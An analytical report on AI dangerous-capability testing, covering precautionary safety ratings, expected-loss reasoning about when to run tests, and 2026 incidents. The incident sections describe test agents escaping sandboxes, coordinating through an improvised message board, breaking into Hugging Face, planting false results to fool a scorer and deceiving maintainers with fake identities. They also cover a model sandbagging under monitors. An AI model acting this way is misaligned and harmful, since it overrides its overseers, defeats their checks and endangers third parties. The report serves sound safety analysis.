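The main objection to stronger tests is that they produce information that is more useful to attackers. A published success would confirm that an amateur with AI can do the work, and might reveal which model to use. Transcripts would be worse, because they could show which questions got useful answers and where people went wrong. A very realistic trial would also train its participants. Active Site's volunteers practised separate skills, whereas anyone who finished the gold-standard trial would have made a virus from beginning to end.

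Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the ethical risks of publishing before authorising it. Two of the trial's funders were represented on the board, so it wasn't entirely independent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep study plans in a secure register. Independent reviewers could then check the methods before a trial starts, without the methods being made public.

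Secrecy also makes bad tests harder to spot. Ho and Berg found that companies often left out details that seemed important and unlikely to help an attacker. For one trial, Anthropic said a result would be worrying if it was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg note that companies have an incentive to test too lightly or report too little.

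A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of participants, the elicitation effort, the scoring range and the overall results, but show the task materials and transcripts only to vetted reviewers. The journal handled Urbina's paper similarly. Developers of closed models could also strengthen their safeguards before anyone publishes an alarming result. Righetti warns that good safeguards take months to build, so companies should start before a trial shows they need them. Some companies have already added safeguards without waiting for proof.

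## Treating a model as dangerous without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed them for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 was such a model, but its policy also applies the protections when the company hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below that capability threshold.

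Under a precautionary designation, a developer assumes a model has a dangerous ability once tests can no longer rule it out, and adds the corresponding safeguards. Evaluators don't have to keep pushing the model until it succeeds, so they may avoid creating the dangerous model or usable recipe that a conclusive test could produce.

### Claude Opus 4

In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and worrying at 5, the threshold that Ho and Berg questioned. Although the result was below 2.8 and every participant made critical errors, Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out a dangerous capability.

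That was reasonable for such a small trial. Each average has a reported margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could range from 1.3 to 6.3 at the extremes. Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as alarming, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well below the 27 that would have worried Anthropic and one fewer than the previous model.

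After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next model, Claude Opus 4, even without proof that it was dangerous. The company says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. It might remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold for requiring them.

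Anthropic still had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. It also released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3 protections because it believed it could rule out the need for them. But its trial used an early version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released model.

### OpenAI's two "High" ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, as High in biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the company's earlier models were already very close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over it.

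The evidence of improvement was modest. SecureBio found that the agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work, though its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the tests and safeguards, concludes that it performed similarly to models like o3. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous, but believed that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

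OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on practice networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the practice networks had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack.

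Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency. On the web test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, so a fairly small gain may have changed the rating. OpenAI again said it had no definitive evidence, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

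A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of tests and the opinions of experts. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and kept testing.

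OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

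In the three earlier cases, the developer acted without establishing that the model had reached the threshold. Here the precaution covered less than four weeks, until more testing established whether it had. The extra testing also produced dangerous information by finding two unreported flaws in real software, which attackers would value. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

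### When another test is worth running

A developer that has already decided to add safeguards should run a further test only if the result could change what it does. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, $D$ the damage if it is released with light safeguards, $q$ the share of that damage that strong safeguards would prevent, and $S$ the cost of those safeguards, including the burden on users. Strong safeguards are worthwhile if

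$$p > \frac{S}{qD}.$$

A test can affect the decision only if some possible result would move $p$ across that threshold. Even then, the test is worth running only if the losses it prevents are, on average, greater than its financial cost and the harm from testing combined.

The expected-loss model, which adds the damage from missed dangers to the harm from testing, shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage from a missed danger, $D$, is 100, that strong safeguards prevent 90% of it but add a loss of 4, and that a medium-effort test has left a 15% chance that the model has the ability. The safeguards reduce the expected loss whenever that chance is above 4.4%, so the developer should add them. The expected loss is then 5.5 (4 from the safeguards and 1.5 from the damage they fail to prevent), compared with 15 without them.

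Suppose a heavy test would find the ability in two out of three cases where it exists. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 5.6%, which is still above the line for keeping the safeguards. The developer would keep them whatever the result, so the test is useless even if it is free and harmless.

If the safeguards impose a loss of 8, they are worth keeping only when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 8.9%, and a clean test result would justify removing them. The test now reduces the expected loss by 2.7, from 9.5 to 6.8, before counting any harm the test itself causes. It isn't worth running if that harm is 13, but it is if better containment cuts the harm to 1.3.

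This helps explain why it made sense for Anthropic to prepare early. It had already built much of the protection when it had to decide about Opus 4, so less work remained and there was less to gain from proving that the model didn't need the protection.

OpenAI also takes a precautionary approach when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, by counting refusals as successes. This distorts the score little when refusals are rare, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, which refused or gave only a safe partial answer to 8.3% of the questions on one biology test. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model, did so on 30%, and counting all of those as successes could greatly overstate its ability.

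### The burden on ordinary users

Precaution has a downside if the safeguards stop people from doing legitimate work. Anthropic aimed its filters for Opus 4 at a narrow range of biological weapons information. It still expected some false alarms, so it let vetted organisations get exemptions.

Such a narrow boundary is harder to draw in cyber. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* points out that attackers and the people who test systems for weaknesses use the same techniques. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work that doesn't appear related to security. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities. Defenders therefore lose some of the help that would let them fix flaws before attackers find them, so $S$ is probably much higher than in biology,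 and a test that could justify lifting the restrictions is more valuable.

### What a "High" rating leaves out

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same High rating in biology as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, and GPT-5.3-Codex got the rating too. A model that barely reaches the threshold and one far above it can get the same rating. Once a company assumes a model is High, it has less reason to pay for a test that would tell the two apart.

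Safeguards that are good enough for a model just above a threshold may not be good enough for one far above it. In the example, safeguards that stop 90% of the damage leave a loss of 10 if the model has the ability. If the model could cause three times as much damage, the same safeguards would leave a loss of 30.

A precautionary rating is also easy to mistake for a finding, as Altman's wording shows. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but anyone using the ratings to track how quickly AI is becoming dangerous needs to know which case applies.

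Developers can still test a model after giving it a precautionary rating. OpenAI did this for cyber capabilities, which is how it noticed the possible move from High to Critical within days. But it has since retired two of the tests it used for the High rating because models had become too good at them. Measuring how far a model is above a threshold requires harder tests than detecting that it has reached the threshold.

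### When the safeguards aren't good enough

Precaution works badly when no available safeguard can prevent most of the damage, as is usual with open-weight models. Being cautious then means cancelling the release, which is much harder than adding a filter. OpenAI released gpt-oss the month after it rated ChatGPT agent as High, and it relied heavily on a comparison with o3, one of the models that had been close to a High rating. If OpenAI had required itself to rule out the dangerous capability, as it did for ChatGPT agent, it might have had to keep gpt-oss private.

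In the example, suppose the safeguards prevent only 20% of the damage and withholding the model means a loss of 10. At a 15% chance of danger, the expected loss is 15 from releasing it with light safeguards, 16 from releasing it with strong ones, and 10 from withholding it. Withholding is best, but a clean result from the heavy test would make releasing it the better choice. The test is therefore once again worth running, if its cost and harm come to less than 4. Finding out what a model can do becomes more useful as the model gets harder to protect.

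Closed models can have this problem too. Anthropic built its ASL-3 security to resist sophisticated attackers other than states, so it may not be enough to protect a model with an ability that a state would want. OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development and release because its protections weren't ready.

One of those protections is software that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI has seen this mostly when it told Astra to evade monitoring, and it judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient for release.

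### Testing the safeguards instead

The best reply to these objections is that evaluators can put the effort they save into testing the safeguards. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in early 2025 that Lawrence Chan of METR expected companies to stop arguing that a model can't do dangerous things and to argue instead that it can't do them while people are monitoring it closely. Evaluators would then have to test the monitoring, which Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to do.

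Companies have since done a lot more of this work. Anthropic pays researchers who find "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past all its protections. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once 36% of the time. The refusal rate covers only the model, and an attacker using the public product would also have to get past separate filters and account monitoring.

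Testing safeguards does less lasting damage than eliciting a dangerous ability, because a developer can block a jailbreak once testers find it, but nobody can take back a working recipe for a weapon once it has leaked. Anthropic aims to block jailbreaks within days or weeks of their discovery.

However, under-elicitation can also be a problem when testing a filter, because an attacker who tries harder than the testers may still get past it. In its own testing, Anthropic found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. It also found that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, so evaluators need at least some capability testing to check whether a jailbroken model is still capable enough to help an attacker.

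### The next level still needs a test

In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Once Anthropic accepts that a model is at CB-1, it can concentrate on the safeguards. Placing a model below CB-2 still requires a claim about what the model can't do, and the reliability of that claim depends on how hard evaluators tried to elicit the ability.

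OpenAI has the same problem with the Critical level in biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for proxy tasks, such as predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that task, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, against a provisional threshold of 0.60. On another task, predicting which animals' cells certain bat viruses can enter, Astra scored 0.42 and the version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set these thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts, and it expects to revise them. The scores are well below the thresholds, but removing refusals is only one way to elicit more ability.

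The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 also puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the safety report on the company's Mythos Preview model. This could help with models that are far above a threshold, but it may also make companies less likely to add safeguards automatically when they can't rule out a dangerous ability.

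Anthropic could assume that its models have reached CB-2 as well. But it would then need safeguards that work against better-equipped attackers, possibly including states, and probably no AI company can protect a model from a determined state. Until such protection is possible, Anthropic will have to keep testing whether its models have reached CB-2.

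## OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent gets software with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, but some of the choices OpenAI made to bring out the most its models could do also made the attack more likely.

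### How OpenAI set up the test

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run ExploitGym without its products' safety classifiers. It could hardly have used them, because they would have flagged the agents' work on the tasks themselves. It had also deliberately left off other safeguards that it uses when its products work on long tasks.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives more detail about how the tests were set up. The agents had a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any customer can use. Their instructions were short and generic, whereas those in OpenAI's coding product encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI already had software that checked the reasoning of its internal coding agents for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on coding work rather than on research runs like these. The agents had no direct internet access,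 but they could all reach the same internal service for installing software packages, which turned out to be the weak point.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells, with reduced safeguards, and a research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so no release decision depended on its result, which weakens the case for testing it so hard. The result could still have helped OpenAI decide how closely to guard the model or what to expect from later ones, but neither use was urgent enough to justify weak containment.

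### From the first signs to disclosure

The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote to the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent couldn't open the linked documents it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, and it tried to get around the block on internet access. On 12 May another agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and replied, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

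On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity continued and brought the service down late on 4 July.

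That outage led to a proper investigation. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and started a clean copy. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the messages were. The repairs therefore blocked one way out of the sandbox but didn't address why agents were looking for one. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up new message boards.

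The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one unit of its production systems to having administrator-level access in several parts of those systems. They copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

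OpenAI connected its tests to the intrusion at Hugging Face only after another alert on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July, staff investigating the incident found material from Hugging Face among files that agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The decision of 27 June looks like the worst mistake. By then the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, and stopping a test run would have lost some computing time and caused a delay. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

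### Unsolvable tasks and large budgets

A comparison of tasks provides the best evidence that the push for maximum ability raised the risk. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

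Many of these tasks may have no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that in some tasks the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag, which ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

Reasoning budgets mattered too. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Part of this may be simple exposure. If an agent has a constant chance $p$ of starting to probe during each million tokens, its chance of doing so within $n$ million tokens is

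$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ were 1%, a figure made up for illustration, about 5% of agents would probe their sandbox within 5 million tokens and about 40% within 50 million. Long runs would be riskier even if agents behaved no worse late in a run than early on. OpenAI's account suggests that agents did behave worse later, often turning to more forbidden methods as time went on.

The two factors also reinforce each other. An agent that solves its task stops, so most of the extra tokens go to agents that are stuck, many of them on tasks that nobody can solve. Extra tokens on those tasks add a lot of risk and no information. Evaluators can't drop every task that no model has solved, because some of them would reveal a new level of ability. They could ask an expert to solve each task before including it, though this may be impractical for the hardest ones. It would be easier to start with a modest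 token budget and raise it only for runs that someone is watching closely.

The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its own task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the first agent handed over its notes. The larger budget allowed the new agent to become one of the main organisers. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments that agents gave each other.

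Increasing the number of runs is another way to push harder. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them joined the main board. A small test can easily miss behavior that so few agents show.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, examine the agents' conduct. They found that the roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

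OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test solutions, but the inquiry found that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to derive the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer. About 60% were mainly interested in it, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

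OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had derived. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist.

The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One justified it with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

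Agents had planted false results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the researchers had. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. These cases are still worrying because human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, leading models will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. There is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident is to takeover, and these agents were still only pursuing a test score. But she is right that they made little effort to hide from humans, and more secretive agents would have been much harder to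 catch.

The inquiry had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, almost entirely with data from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't repeat the test with smaller budgets or different instructions.

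Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were also too long to read in full, often many millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. They report that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

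OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and that they took no payment. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

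Critics online found the terms unacceptable, objecting to the small team, the narrow dates and the use of a model to investigate its own conduct. One argued that an inquiry can't be independent if the company decides what to redact and whether to invite the investigators back. That critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get, by law if necessary. Another pointed out in reply that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data was inadequate.

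The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such inquiries to establish both the motives behind misconduct and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The agreed questions covered the motives but not their origins in training. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, since its transcripts account for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but nearly all the information about the causes comes from OpenAI.

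### Effort compared with the other causes

The strongest rival explanation is that the model learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply, though the overall rate of such communication stayed fairly flat. Part of the research model's training took place while the first message board was open, so the model may have picked up the habit there.

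The incidents in May came from training tasks about spreadsheets and proteins, not from a cyber test with maximum budgets, so ExploitGym's settings can't be the whole explanation. But the agent couldn't get a file it needed in those tasks, which made them similar to the unsolvable tasks in July. Impossible tasks therefore probably helped to teach the behaviour and later to trigger it.

The research model's 95% share doesn't show that training caused the misbehaviour. Without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, we can't tell whether the research model was more likely to misbehave or just more common. OpenAI's training also can't be the only cause of such behaviour, since other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too, and AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber tests.

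Instructions may have made a large difference. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks outside systems. Based on experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI estimates that its production harness (the scaffolding used in its products) and system prompt can cut this tendency more than 100-fold. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another.

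If the estimate is even roughly right, evaluators should use such instructions unless they greatly reduce the score. The estimate doesn't cover their effect on the score, but it would probably be small, because an attacker wants an agent that attacks the chosen target and has little need for it to attack anything else. Evaluators would still need containment, since a 100-fold cut in 700 attacking agents would leave 7, and one agent that finds a way out can tell the rest. With so few agents, though, the message board might never have got going.

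Missing monitors are the simplest explanation for why the attack went on so long. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company expanded that monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run. Still, monitoring that doesn't intervene doesn't make a model perform worse, so leaving it out didn't improve the measurement.

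Finally, the shared package service let the agents in thousands of separate runs act as a group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. Giving each agent its own copy of the packages would have made acting as a group much harder. It might not have contained every agent, though, because OpenAI reports that two agents independently broke out of the first layer of their sandbox on 9 July.

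The evidence suggests that heavy effort made an existing tendency much more likely to cause harm. With better containment, that effort might have led to nothing worse than some failed attempts. OpenAI needed to switch off the classifiers and allow long runs to measure maximum cyber ability, but it could have monitored the runs, avoided connecting them through a shared service and included fewer tasks without a solution.

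The July incident also shows that effort can weaken containment, whereas the simple model at the start of this report treats them as separate influences on test harm. Agents that worked for days found previously unknown flaws in the sandbox, so a sandbox that is good enough for a medium-effort test may not be good enough for a heavy one. Christiano argued in 2023 that accidents during testing were much the smaller danger, but he was discussing models that couldn't find such flaws.

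### What the test still measured

OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a given flaw. Many agents spent their time looking for other ways to get a passing score, which could have made the models seem either more or less capable than they were.

A derived flag would have counted as a success, making the model look more skilled than it was. This may have happened before. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If the same is true of the tasks, about 270 to 360 of them can't be solved as intended, yet OpenAI counts only 198 that no model has ever answered correctly. Either the estimate is too high or models have answered some tasks correctly in ways the test didn't intend.

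Other behaviour would have lowered the scores. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. One recruiter urged a reluctant agent to go ahead, arguing that the information would save hundreds. Several runs seem to have ended when such an experiment went wrong, and those failures don't show whether the agent could have solved its task. Agents with identical tasks also formed teams, so evaluators could no longer treat repeated attempts as independent.

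The agents also downloaded a large private dataset belonging to CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and put an encrypted copy of some private CyberGym material in a public place. Anyone who uses those tasks in future will have to consider whether a model has already seen them.

OpenAI took the incident as evidence, beyond what it had planned to collect, that the abilities seen in cyber tests carry over to real systems. The incident is more convincing than a score on a practice task. But hundreds of cooperating agents carried it out, mostly running on a model that no customer could use, so it can't replace the result OpenAI was after. OpenAI also got this evidence only because Hugging Face was broken into.

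In OpenAI's tests with the largest budgets, models did a lot of research into how to fool a scorer, and an evaluator who saw only the final scores would not have known.

### The immediate response

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones by the next day. It disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. At first it also cut off all outside network access from the test environment, and it later removed the package service from that environment. It told the software's maker about the flaws that the agents had found and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow its research.

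OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and test runs of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. In late July, ExploitGym was still off, and OpenAI wasn't automatically allowing lower-risk cyber tests to restart either.

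On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, even by its own researchers. It also encrypted the research model. These steps removed the most obvious danger but also prevented the most direct test of the causes, which would have been to rerun the same agents in a secure environment with smaller budgets and only solvable tasks.

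## The UK institute's tests with open internet access

On 25 July, AISI started a cyber evaluation in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did after finding their own way onto the internet. By 28 July, some of AISI's agents had tried to deceive strangers and plant malicious code in public software. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), none of the agents escaped from the sandbox or tried to.

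AISI ran seven models on one of its practice networks and on a new one to compare the two networks. It did 122 runs in all, including 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it included no rules for using the internet.

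AISI turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also had the developers' safety classifiers switched off. It says both choices were common practice in tests of leading models.

### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

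These rates are hard to compare because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages in which it offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's first action involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

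In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

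In 2023 GPT-4 needed a hired worker to get past a CAPTCHA. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that Mythos 5 solved one CAPTCHA itself and that GPT-5.6 Sol got past them four times. After GitHub, the site that hosts the project, suspended the agents' accounts, an agent posed as a human and appealed. Unlike ARC's team, AISI had nobody who could stop a run before an agent dealt with strangers.

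AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but it did find that some actions had a limited effect. Herald Business reports that the agents' malicious code ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

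Nobody knows how far the agents believed any of this was real. In the reasoning that Herald Business quotes, Mythos 5 first suspected that the whole internet was a simulation, then decided that GitHub and the consequences were probably real. AISI calls the overall evidence mixed. If an agent thought it was in a fictional exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test, but the people it contacted were in just as much danger.

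### How AISI found out

At 10:56 am on 28 July, AISI's security team got an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day, after working with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

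The response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation, so it relied on general security monitoring. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that hadn't run into those restrictions might have continued for longer.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". That seems closer to the truth than AISI's own account, which presents the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation. AISI had set out to measure hacking skill on a practice network, and it learned about the deception from a security alert. The test setting did help afterwards, because AISI had records of every run and could work out what the agents had done.

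### The causes AISI named

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to solve the task. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, but when the obvious approaches failed, they kept looking for others, some of which involved real people.

The task was hard, and AISI mistakenly made it harder in a number of runs by setting up the prompt in a way that led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. This resembles OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, where agents on unsolved tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat. But the faulty prompts can't be the whole cause, because in some of AISI's runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

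AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off other people's systems or avoid manipulating people. It says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed such instructions. Adding the instructions would have taken almost no effort, and OpenAI's preliminary results suggest that they can help a great deal with the right scaffolding.

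According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's technical report lists the disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors. AISI had to disable them to measure hacking skill, so the open internet connection was the better thing to change. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its own systems but did little to protect anyone else.

### An old judgement about risk

AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and concedes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This is probably the most useful admission in its account, because the original judgement may well have been right. A model that can't invent a convincing identity or write working malicious code does little damage with an internet connection, but AISI kept the same setting for models that could do both.

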